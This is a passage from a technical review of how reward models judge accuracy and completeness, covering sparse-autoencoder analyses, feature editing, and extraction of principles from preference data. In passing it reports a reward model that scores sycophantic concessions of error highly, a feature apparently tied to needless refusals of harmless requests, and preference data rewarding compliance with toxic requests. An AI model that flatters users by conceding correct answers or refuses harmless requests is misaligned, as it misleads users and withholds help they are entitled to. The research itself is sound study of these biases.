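Changing the preference data shifts the factuality score by 8.5 to 12.9 points, while changing the base model shifts it by at most 6.3. Malik and colleagues conclude that the base model matters most for mathematics, where Qwen is strong. That fits the Skywork column. With the Tulu data, however, the three models differ by only about 2 points, which is too little to mean much on 183 questions.

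The base model must still supply most of the facts, because a comparison doesn't identify the false claim in the losing answer. Consistent with this, a 70-billion-parameter version of the Tulu model scored 79.6% on factuality with the Tulu data, 5.3 points above the 8-billion-parameter version. Most likely, pretraining provides the knowledge and the preferences affect how much the score depends on it. A direct test would have to follow the truth direction from a base model into its reward model and measure how much that direction affects the score.

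*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) shows how much a reward model can gain from training that involves no comparisons. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues trained 40 chat models on the same small preference dataset and found that the best base models beat the Llama model in their size group by 3% to 14% on RewardBench. In a separate test, a reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, while one built on a version also trained on example answers scored 84.2, with the largest gains on difficult chat questions and safety.

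Versions that then went through further training, including preference training, made worse reward models, scoring 81.6 and 80.2. Malik and colleagues, who used far more preference data, found no such decline on RewardBench 2. The RewardBench categories mix many qualities, so we can't attribute the gain from example answers to accuracy in particular.

No comparable evidence seems to exist for completeness. Neither benchmark scores it separately, and the probe scores of reward models and base models combine it with correctness. An experiment could use two-part prompts and length-matched answers that address one part or both. If a base model's activations already separated the two kinds of answer, preference training wouldn't need to create the distinction. Researchers could then train that model on preference sets that differ only in how often the more complete answer wins, and see whether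 the score gap between full and partial answers changes.

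## Sparse features and interventions inside the reward model

Changing one quality inside a reward model without affecting the others is hard, because the network may not represent each quality separately.

### Why a criterion need not have its own unit

Suppose a reward model's top layer has only two numbers:

h₁ = accuracy + completeness

h₂ = accuracy − completeness

Suppose also that the score is simply h₁. Three answers then come out as follows:

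| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but incomplete | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inaccurate but complete | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Accurate and complete | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A linear probe that computes (h₁ + h₂)/2 recovers accuracy exactly. But the reward model gives the first two answers the same score, because they differ only in h₂, which doesn't affect the score.

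An extra unit of either accuracy or completeness always raises this model's score by 1. But h₁ and h₂ each mix the two qualities, so raising h₁ alone by 2 has the same effect as adding one unit of each quality. To change accuracy alone, a researcher has to raise h₁ and h₂ by the same amount, which requires knowing the right direction in advance.

In a real layer, h has thousands of numbers, but the network may represent more qualities than that. If it does, their directions can't all be at right angles, so a change along one direction also changes the values along others.

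### How a sparse autoencoder takes a score apart

A sparse autoencoder searches for useful directions without anyone naming the qualities first. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, one column of W_dec. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Some versions add a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature strengths instead of fixing the number of active features. The objective includes no human labels or reward, so the features are whatever allows the network to rebuild typical activations from a few parts.

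Researchers then need names for thousands of features, and they usually get them from a language model that reads the texts on which each feature is most active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a prompt that marks the important words in each text. The model must give one short description without listing alternative interpretations, and it may leave out uninformative examples. These instructions will tend to produce a tidy label even for a feature that has no single meaning.

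If the autoencoder works on the layer that feeds the score, the score splits into one contribution per feature:

r = h · w = Σ zᵢ (dᵢ · w) + b · w + e · w

Here e is the part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, calls dᵢ · w the feature's reward alignment. Researchers can calculate this alignment for every feature without running the model again. The features leave a small part of the variation in reward unexplained because of the error e. For a feature in an earlier layer, researchers have to change its strength, run the remaining layers and measure the change in the score.

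In the two-number example, the direction for accuracy is (1, 1)/√2 and the direction for completeness is (1, −1)/√2. The accurate but incomplete answer activates only the accuracy feature, with a strength of 2.83. Multiplying this by the feature's reward alignment of 0.71 gives a contribution of 2, which is the whole score. For the inaccurate but complete answer, the whole score comes from the completeness feature. The decomposition therefore shows that the two equal scores come from different features, which can't be seen from the scores alone.

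However, training might not produce only those two features. Rebuilding the activation for the accurate and complete answer takes both of them, with a combined strength of 5.66. A third feature that points along h₁ could rebuild it alone with a strength of 4. If the autoencoder has room, the pressure for sparsity favours adding this "good answer" feature, and the accuracy feature is then inactive on answers that are both accurate and complete. This is called absorption, in which one feature takes over cases that seem to belong to another. A researcher who switched off the accuracy feature would see no change in the scores of the best answers, and might wrongly conclude that accuracy did not affect those scores.

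### Phrases, web addresses and film reviews

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made an early attempt to apply this method to human feedback. They studied small Pythia language models that had already been trained to earn a reward, so their results concern what those models learned rather than what a reward model learned. In one experiment, a model earned reward for positive continuations of film reviews. GPT-4 labelled 50 features from the trained model and 50 from the original. The labels mentioned opinions or reviews of films for 21 of the trained model's features and 13 of the original's.

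Marks and colleagues doubted that the original model devoted 13 of those 50 features to films. All the texts were film reviews, so GPT-4 could not distinguish a feature for negative opinions from one for negative film reviews. They also concluded that such counts couldn't show whether the model had properly internalised the reward.

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) developed the idea further, with probes that use sparse features of a trained language model to estimate the feedback implicit in its activations. The study compares these estimates with the true feedback, then checks whether the features associated with positive feedback match those GPT-4 describes as related to the training goal. This too is evidence about the language model that received the feedback.

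In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an internet forum post, Logan Riggs examined a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on data from HH-RLHF. Riggs used autoencoders with 32,000 features at each of six layers and selected the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest gaps in reward. Riggs estimated each feature's effect on the score with a linear approximation, then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time to measure their real effects.

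Most of the features Riggs explored in detail were about phrases. The score fell when an answer contained "I don't know", repetition or a web address. It rose when the answer included "Thank you. No problem!" or a concession that the user was right. Removing the "I don't know" feature raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Riggs also wrote new answers containing these phrases, and their scores moved as predicted, which is good evidence that the phrases influence this model.

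Some of these influences work against accuracy. Conceding an error raised the score even when the original answer was right, such as naming Mark Twain as the author of *Huckleberry Finn*. The reward model probably learned to penalize web addresses from the preference data. A reader counted the training pairs in which only one answer contained "https://" and found that this answer was rejected in 940 pairs and preferred in 199.

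Another reader asked whether people could find the same patterns without an autoencoder, by reading and editing high-scoring answers. Riggs replied that features can also reveal what an edit changes by accident. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length may also remove its final full stop, and a feature for punctuation would show this. Detecting these accidental changes would help with the main weakness of editing experiments.

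The study is only weak evidence that reward models lack a feature for accuracy. The model was small and, in Riggs's view, poor at separating preferred answers from rejected ones. The search also covered only the pairs with the most extreme gaps. Riggs mentions features that seemed to reward correct grammar and staying on topic, but the post doesn't examine them.

### A score made of sparse features

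Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a sparse autoencoder into the reward model itself and call the resulting model SARM. Their largest version starts from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They train the autoencoder on activations from that model's middle layer, taken at the ends of sentences in web text. This autoencoder has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once.

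They then discard the upper half of the language model and give each feature a weight w. The encoder stays fixed while the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts these weights and the lower half of the language model, using about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs. The score is

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

There is no reconstruction error, so every score is exactly the sum of at most 192 contributions. This is an advantage over explaining an ordinary reward model after training. However, the lower layers keep changing as the reward model trains, so a feature may come to respond to different text. GPT-4o labels the features after this training, so the labels apply to the finished model, but the original sparse training no longer guarantees that each feature has one meaning.

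Zhang and colleagues publish ten labelled features, with these weights in units of 0.0001:

| Features that raise the score | Weight | Features that lower the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | 8.01 | Risk-taking and consequences (of crime) | −8.85 |
| General advice | 7.63 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
| Ethical considerations | 7.06 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
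| Guidance and support | 3.60 | Violence and crime | −5.76 |
| Numerical calculations | 3.51 | Instructions for illegal acts | −5.46 |

Zhang and colleagues mention factual accuracy among the behaviours that positive features often reflect, but none of the ten features is for accuracy or completeness. The two about calculation come closest, but a feature can respond to a topic without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The texts that activate "numerical calculations" include two solutions to what looks like the same problem, about heating water by 12 °C. One gives 2,496 joules and the other 2,508. The second is right for 50 grams of water, so the feature apparently raises the scores of both right and wrong answers.

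SARM does well on RewardBench 2 overall, but not because it is better on factuality:

| Model | Overall | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, largest version | 73.6 | 68.5 |
| Same design with a randomly initialised encoder | 68.4 | 65.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (ordinary reward model) | 71.8 | 69.7 |
| Tulu-3-8B (ordinary reward model) | 68.7 | 76.4 |

Replacing the pretrained encoder with random weights lowers the overall score by 5.2 points but the factuality score by only 2.8. Each factuality score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the pretrained features may contribute little to judging factual accuracy. On mathematics, the random weights score slightly higher (64.5 against 63.9).

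The team also tested whether they could adjust the model's preferences by editing its weights. They multiplied the weight of the feature most strongly associated with safe answers by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose clearly, while other scores hardly changed. The score is a weighted sum, so a larger weight had to change it wherever the feature was active. The experiment therefore shows that the feature was active mainly on the intended answers. Nobody has published the same test for a feature that responds to accuracy.

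Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, who are not the team behind DynaCF, provide a useful check on accuracy figures of this kind. They leave a language model unchanged and select 256 autoencoder features, half of them more often active on preferred answers and half on rejected ones. They measure the model's activation along each feature's direction and train a small network to score answers from those 256 numbers. For comparison, they also trained networks on random directions and on the whole activation. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each network ranked correctly:

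| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected feature directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The selected directions do best among the reduced inputs, but random directions are only 1.4 to 2.9 points behind. A few hundred random directions evidently preserve most of the relevant information. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model's named features correctly explain its choices.

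Some SparseRM features have labels about wrong or untrue remarks, the closest any of these studies comes to a feature for accuracy. But these features may respond to text that calls something false rather than to text that is false. They also come from a language model with no reward-model training, so they don't show what training on preferences adds.

### Safety features and the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each reward model's own activations, three quarters of the way through the network. For each feature they calculated

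sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

where hᵢ⁺ is the feature's total activation on preferred answers, hᵢ⁻ its total on rejected ones, and C a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and the team kept 32 that received the top rating. The highest-ranked feature responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Others respond to data privacy, insults, hacking and refusals to help with crimes.

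To test these features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs in which the preferred answer was most clearly the safer one. They reversed the labels of those pairs and trained new reward models. The table gives the results for the 1-billion-parameter model when they reversed 5% of the labels, with other ways of choosing the pairs for comparison:

| How the team chose the pairs | Safety score | Chat score |
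|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's score gaps | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By the 32 safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Using the features to choose which labels to reverse did by far the most targeted damage. Reversing only 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered the safety score to 83.1. Removing the 4% of pairs that did least to teach safety raised the score from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger.

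This is strong evidence that the features identify the pairs from which a reward model learns safety. It is only indirect evidence about the original reward model, because the experiment changes the training data for a new model without changing any feature in the original. A good detector of unsafe text built without the original reward model might have found the same pairs.

In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues tested influence directly by multiplying one safety feature's activation by 5 while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 ordinary chat pairs. The preferred answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. The feature therefore selectively influences the score, although 40 pairs is a small sample and a fivefold increase may be far outside the feature's normal range.

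SAFER could not have found features for accuracy or completeness, because its data concern safety and it keeps only features with the highest safety rating. Shi and colleagues leave qualities such as helpfulness and reasoning to future work.

### Switching off formatting

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, removed features from existing reward models without retraining them. They had a language model write 500 answers with headings, lists and bold type, then produce plain versions with the same words. They ran both versions through a reward model and used a published autoencoder, trained on the base model Llama 3.1 8B, to find features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. They set the ten best candidates to zero, rebuilt the activations from the remaining features, and ran the rest of the reward model on the result.

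They tested this on six reward models using RM-Bench, where formatting helps the right answer on Easy pairs and the wrong one on Hard pairs. They also tried a simpler edit, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations. These are the average scores across the six models:

| Version of the reward models | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
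| Ten format features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Removing the ten features raises the score on Hard pairs by 7.3 points and lowers it on Easy pairs by 5.1, as expected if the edit made formatting count for less. Removal also comes closer than the fivefold increase in SAFER to showing that the reward model uses the features, because it removes them from ordinary answers instead of pushing a feature to an unusual level.

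The edit doesn't seem to make the models better at judging content, since scores on Normal pairs, where both answers have the same formatting, fell slightly in all six models. Scores on Hard pairs most likely rose because formatting counts for less after the edit, so the models' existing sensitivity to content decides more of those pairs.

Sun and colleagues conclude that this kind of edit requires sparse features, because subtracting the average difference left the models almost unable to judge answers. They attribute this failure to entanglement between formatting and content. But their comparison doesn't test that explanation fairly, because subtracting the average difference changes the activations of every answer by the same amount, whether the answer is formatted or plain. If the later layers were linear, this would shift both scores in a pair equally and leave every preference unchanged.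 The failure may therefore come largely from later layers receiving activations unlike any they received in training.

A fairer alternative would remove only as much of the formatting direction as each answer contains. In the work on language-model judges described earlier, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed a length direction without reducing agreement with people, so some edits of this kind can work without sparse features.

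Suppressing features can also have serious side effects. When Sun and colleagues suppressed the ten features they had found in a Skywork reward model in a different model, a Tulu reward model, its score rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard pairs but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy pairs and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal pairs. They suggest that the Tulu model uses the same features to assess clarity or structure. If so, some of the apparent formatting bias could be part of how the model identifies a well-organised or complete answer.

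### What the autoencoder fails to rebuild

Another side effect of SteerRM's intervention is that it replaces the original activations with imperfect copies. Sun and colleagues found that this replacement alone, with no features removed, changed the reward score by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 in the first ten layers. Such changes can reverse a preference if they differ between the two answers. The main results compare the edited models with the originals rather than with models that had their activations replaced but kept every feature, so some of the small loss on Normal pairs may come from the replacement.

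The errors grew sharply after the tenth layer. Sun and colleagues think the later layers contain patterns specific to the reward model, which an autoencoder trained on the base model can't represent well. They therefore searched only the first ten layers, and found most of the formatting features in the second to fourth.

This restriction matters little for formatting, since a network can recognise a pair of asterisks in its early layers. It probably matters much more for accuracy and completeness, which require combining the prompt, the answer and, for accuracy, knowledge of the subject. The search therefore left out the layers most likely to represent these criteria. Training the autoencoder on the reward model itself, as Shi and colleagues did, may help, but Riggs's autoencoders were also trained this way, and the ones for later layers were still less accurate and harder to interpret.

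### Labels and dictionary size

Sun and colleagues also show that automatic labels can mislead. One of their features responds to the asterisks that mark bold type, but its published label is about passages that highlight key attributes. Another responds to bold and italic markers, but its label is about data structures and functions in programming. Someone who searched the labels for formatting would miss both. The labels have some basis, since programmers often use these markers, but they describe the context where the features usually appear instead of what activates them.

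A feature's explanation can also be misleading about the direction of the feature's effect. One SAFER feature is more active on rejected answers, even though GPT-4o's explanation of it, about avoiding harm and promoting respect, sounds like a reason to prefer an answer. In one of the example pairs, a user asks how to perform a move in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the rejected answer refuses because the move is not "a safe or positive activity". The feature may therefore respond partly to needless refusals.

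Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human raters on 500 randomly chosen features, and the two gave identical ratings for more than 80% of them. But they were rating relevance to safety, and two raters can agree that a feature concerns safety without agreeing on what activates it. To test a label properly, researchers would have to use it to predict the feature's activity on new texts, including some where the content the label describes appears in an unusual context.

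The number of features in the autoencoder, or dictionary size, affects which features there are to label. A small dictionary might have one feature for factual errors, while a larger one might split it into wrong dates, faulty arithmetic and misattributed quotations. None of these would have the label "accuracy", even if together they amounted to that criterion. Riggs found a simple case of splitting, in which one feature responded to repeated text and another to the punctuation after it. Removing both closed more of the gap in reward than removing one, but not all of it.

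Tests with different dictionary sizes have mostly measured performance. In a smaller version of SARM, increasing the dictionary from 8 to 32 times the layer's width left the overall score between 62.5 and 63.9, and factuality varied between 55.6 and 60.2 with no clear trend. When Shi and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels, the safety score fell to 65.0 with 8,192 features, 71.8 with 16,384 and 68.4 with 32,768. These results suggest that the methods work at several sizes, but they don't show whether the same features appear each time. Marks and colleagues controlled for this by keeping only features that appeared in two dictionaries of different sizes.

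The absence of "accuracy" from published lists of features is therefore weak evidence that reward models lack the criterion. A better search would start from the criterion, as SteerRM does with formatting. Researchers could collect pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy, find every feature that responds consistently to the difference, and remove those features together while the reward model scores new answers.

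Finding a feature for completeness would require particularly careful pairs. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares a language model's features on 1,000 pieces of reasoning with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards. The high-reward texts are longer, with a median of 1,211 tokens, so a feature that separates the two groups could respond to good reasoning, a finished solution or length. Matching the pairs for length would not be enough if only the complete answers ended with a conclusion, because a feature for closing phrases would then look like a feature for completeness.

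## Extracting principles from the preference data

The methods described so far look for criteria in a reward model's scores or activations. Researchers can also search for written principles that would reproduce the labellers' choices. The resulting list is readable, but it describes those choices, and a reward model trained on them may have learned something else.

If accuracy and length always go together in the training pairs, as in the earlier example, "prefer the accurate answer" describes the choices correctly even if the reward model scores answers only by length. The model may also use qualities that a short list of principles leaves out. To find out whether the model uses a principle, researchers have to compare the principle with the trained model's scores (the next section covers rubrics fitted to those scores) or change the training data and see whether the model changes. Only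 one of the experiments below includes either test.

### From choices to a short constitution

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat the search as a compression problem. In Constitutional AI, an earlier training method, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, the constitution. The inverse problem starts from the judgments and looks for the constitution c that maximises

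agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

where p_o are the recorded choices and p_M(c) are the choices that a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match.

Nobody can search every possible list of sentences, so the team's algorithm approximates the best one in five steps:

1. Propose: a language model reads one pair and the recorded choice, and suggests principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
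2. Cluster: an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, places similar principles near each other, and a clustering algorithm groups them.
3. Deduplicate: the algorithm keeps one principle from each cluster, picked at random.
4. Test: the language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. On each pair, the principle favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant.
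5. Filter: the algorithm drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

The test and the filter matter most. When Findeis and colleagues removed them, performance fell on all four datasets they tried.

The ranking favours broad principles over reliable ones. With 100 pairs, a principle that applies to 60 and is right on 40 and wrong on 20 scores 20, while one that applies to 15 and is always right scores 15. If the language model detects a difference in accuracy in only 8 of the pairs, the default settings filter accuracy out of the constitution, even if labellers chose the more accurate answer in all 8.

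### Planted principles

Nobody knows the true reasons behind people's choices, so the team first made up choices based on known principles and tested the algorithm on those. Each of three datasets had 30 pairs, 10 for each of three principles. In the first, the choices favored cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. In the second, they favored truthful answers over false ones, helpful answers over useless ones, and polite answers over rude ones. The third reversed the choices in the second.

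On the first and third datasets, GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced the choices better with the extracted constitutions than without them. The constitutions' wording was often close to that of the planted principles. On the second dataset, the only one that rewards truthfulness, the model already agreed with most of the choices when it just picked the best answer, so high agreement there can't show that the algorithm recovered truthfulness. The reversed dataset is a better test, because a language model will rarely choose false, useless or rude answers unless the constitution requires it. Even there, an improvement could come from only one or two of the three principles.

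Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, ran a larger test of this kind. They took 150 rejected answers from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to follow one of five principles from the original Constitutional AI work. The rewrite became the preferred answer. They extracted constitutions from 100 of these pairs and tested them on the other 50.

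They also tried to improve the algorithm, because some of its principles were too specific to be useful. One told the judge to prefer answers that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Their first revision asks for more general principles and keeps the most central one in each cluster instead of a random one. Their second revision also groups pairs whose two answers differ in similar ways, and shows the language model three such pairs at once. The table gives the percentage of test choices that each constitution reproduced, along with a language model's rating, from 1 to 10, of its similarity to the planted list:

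| Constitution | Planted choices reproduced | Similarity to planted list | UltraFeedback choices reproduced | HH-RLHF choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 92.0% | 5.0 | 71.2% | 60.7% |
| First revision | 94.0% | 5.0 | 73.8% | 60.6% |
| Second revision | 93.0% | 5.4 | 76.2% | 60.8% |
| Unrelated principles (cats over dogs, and so on) | 62.5% | 2.2 | 47.0% | 56.6% |
| The planted list itself | – | 5.8 | – | – |

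All three extracted constitutions reproduced more than 90% of the planted choices, but this doesn't show that they recovered all five principles. Every preferred answer was a rewrite of a rejected answer from a harmlessness dataset, so a single principle about avoiding harm might reproduce most of the choices. The similarity ratings were meant to check recovery directly, but the planted list scored only 5.8 out of 10 against itself, so the ratings show little more than that the extracted lists are much closer to the planted one than unrelated principles are.

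### Real choices

The last two columns of the table are for data without planted principles. Henneking and Beger took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, using only pairs whose ratings differed by at least 2 points on a scale of 1 to 5. The constitutions reproduced about three quarters of the preferences in these pairs. When the language model also saw the two ratings while proposing principles, the first revision's score rose from 73.8% to 76.8%. This fits the earlier point that a choice alone omits useful information about how much better the winner was.

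On ordinary HH-RLHF pairs, the constitutions did only about 4 points better than a list about cats and dogs. With 500 test pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so part of that gap could be chance. Henneking and Beger note that the two answers in these pairs often differ so little that people struggle to guess which one was preferred.

Findeis and colleagues had more success with AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. They extracted constitutions from 65 comparisons and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as without one, as expected, since its own preferences already matched the annotators'. When the team reversed every label, GPT-4o reproduced 66% of the reversed labels with a constitution and 27% without. With 324 comparisons for extraction and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%.

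GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions for the reversed labels, did no better than chance. The agreement score therefore depends on both the written principles and the language model that applies them. A principle such as "choose the truthful answer" reproduces the choices only if the judge can tell which answer is truthful, and a reward model trained on the same choices may be better or worse at recognizing truthful answers.

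The extracted principles can suggest biases in the preferences. Findeis and colleagues used the algorithm to generate 400 candidate principles and test them on 1,000 pairs. They then picked out by hand those that suggested a bias, and evaluated only these on about 13,000 choices from three datasets. One favoured overly long answers. It applied to 97% of the pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and matched the visitors' choice in 57% of them. Another favoured numbered lists. It applied to only 12% of the AlpacaEval choices, but matched 73% of those.

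Some constitutions extracted from the original AlpacaEval labels also included principles favoring verbose or redundant answers. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators consciously followed such a rule, and stress that a principle can correlate with choices without being the reason for them. Several constitutions may fit the same data equally well. Unintended correlations are still worth finding, because a reward model trained on the choices can learn them.

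### Features of the difference between two answers

Inverse Constitutional AI can only find principles that a language model proposes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) start instead from the differences between the two answers in a pair. They turn each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, subtract one embedding from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. The autoencoder has only 32 features, about four of which are active for any given pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of the quality it represents and negative when answer B does.

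GPT-5 then reads five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller language model checks this by reading 300 other pairs and picking the answer in each that better fits the description. The team keeps the description only if these choices correlate reliably with the feature's values.

None of this uses the labellers' choices. It shows what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the qualities on which the answers differ enough for choices to reveal a preference. If both answers in every pair were equally accurate, the labellers' choices could not show whether they cared about accuracy.

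The choices come in only at the last step, when a regression estimates how each feature relates to them:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry rule, z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted parameters. The sign of β shows whether people tend to choose or avoid answers with the quality, after allowing for length.

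The team applied this to seven datasets. Four have come up before: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu. PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics, and so does Community Alignment, whose makers prompted one language model for four deliberately different answers. The Reddit data treat the comment with more upvotes as the winner. In the table, the change in win rate compares answers that have the feature with answers that lack it, holding length constant:

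| Dataset | Features with a reliable label | Features that predict choices | Example | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 22 | 7 | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | Uses narrative prose, not lists | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | Is uncertain or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | Informs in several sentences instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging | +44 |
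| Reddit | 25 | 12 | Gives a long explanation or personal anecdote | +29 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu | 19 | 15 | Gives a short, minimal response | −34 |

None of the 160 labels mentions factual accuracy. By a rough count, 40 concern tone, formatting or other aspects of style, and 25 concern how much detail the answer gives. Most of the rest concern the topic or whether the answer refuses, takes a position or asks a question. The closest to accuracy may be a Chatbot Arena feature for answers in which the model falsely claims it can generate images. This feature lowers the win rate by 3 points.

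The features about detail are the closest to completeness, but they don't form one consistent criterion. On Reddit, long explanations or anecdotes raise the win rate by 29 points, but "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lower it by 10. Concise, direct advice raises it by 31. The labels must leave out something that separates these cases, such as whether the extra detail was useful.

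Preferences also vary between datasets and between people. Jokes help an answer on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, the overall preference for lists over prose is very strong, but an estimated 18% of annotators prefer prose.

### How much of the choices the features explain

To see how much the features leave out, Movva and colleagues predicted choices from all of them together and compared the result with that of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned as a reward model on the same data. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. By the team's calculation, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena, 77% for PRISM and 30% for HH-RLHF.

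The comparison measures only how well each method predicts people's choices, so these figures do not mean that two thirds of the reward model's judgments rest on the listed features.

The team also checked the features against the written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had given for their choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that the explanation mentioned at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive ones. This is good evidence that the features concern things people noticed, but weaker evidence about what they wanted, because a match counted regardless of direction. An explanation praising a discussion of AI would match a feature for answers that don't discuss AI.

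Movva and colleagues also ran Inverse Constitutional AI on five of the datasets and compared its ten strongest principles for each dataset with their own ten strongest sparse features. When tested alongside the others from the same method, 43 of the 50 features reliably predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be more general, such as answering the question directly with specifics. They did not include the preference for formatted answers that the sparse features revealed on Chatbot Arena.

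### Whether an embedding can register a false statement

Accuracy is absent from the 160 labels, but this is weak evidence that labellers didn't care about it. The team wanted to study subjective preferences, so it removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, where accuracy would be easiest to see. (An appendix says the filter removed subjective answers instead, but the features that remain are plainly about subjective matters.)

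The embeddings are a further obstacle. Changing "cellular respiration" to "photosynthesis" in the answer about mitochondria will probably move the embedding, but mainly because the answer now mentions a different subject. A wrong date in a biography would probably move it in a different direction. The autoencoder can form a feature for factual error only if errors on many subjects move the embedding in the same direction, and far enough to compete with differences as large as refusing or using lists for one of 32 places.

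Movva and colleagues don't test whether this happens. One could test it by embedding several thousand true statements and a false version of each, looking for a direction that separates true from false on some subjects, and checking whether it also does so on others. Some language models have such a direction in their activations, at least for simple statements, but an embedding model may not preserve it.

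Completeness poses a different problem because the team embeds each answer without its prompt. A feature can reflect how long or detailed an answer is, but not whether it skips the second half of a two-part question, unless the omission is clear from the answer alone. Adding the prompt didn't consistently improve the predictions. Movva and colleagues suggest this is because answers often repeat the important details of the request. Another possible reason is that embeddings are too coarse to show whether an answer meets each part of a request.

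### Changing the choices and retraining

One experiment by Movva and colleagues does connect a description of the data to a trained reward model. On Chatbot Arena, refusal was the feature that most affected visitors' choices. In the pairs where it was most active, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

A reward model trained on these choices scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. The team then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its scores on other skills stayed within the margin of error. In the similar experiment by Shi and colleagues, reversing random labels hardly affected safety, so the gain probably depends on which labels are reversed.

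The experiment is good evidence that the feature picked out choices that had trained the reward model to prefer harmful answers. It doesn't show that the model represents refusals the way the label describes. Nobody could run the same experiment for accuracy with these features, because none of them selects pairs in which the less accurate answer won.

Another finding shows that a correct description of people's choices can differ from what they value. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability lose 34 points of win rate. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that people were rejecting irrelevant remarks. One losing answer to a question about how to build a website began with the environmental impact of having one.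 But a reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise sustainability even when the user asks about it. The regression describes only the choices, so it can't show whether a reward model does this.

### A rubric from 70 pairs

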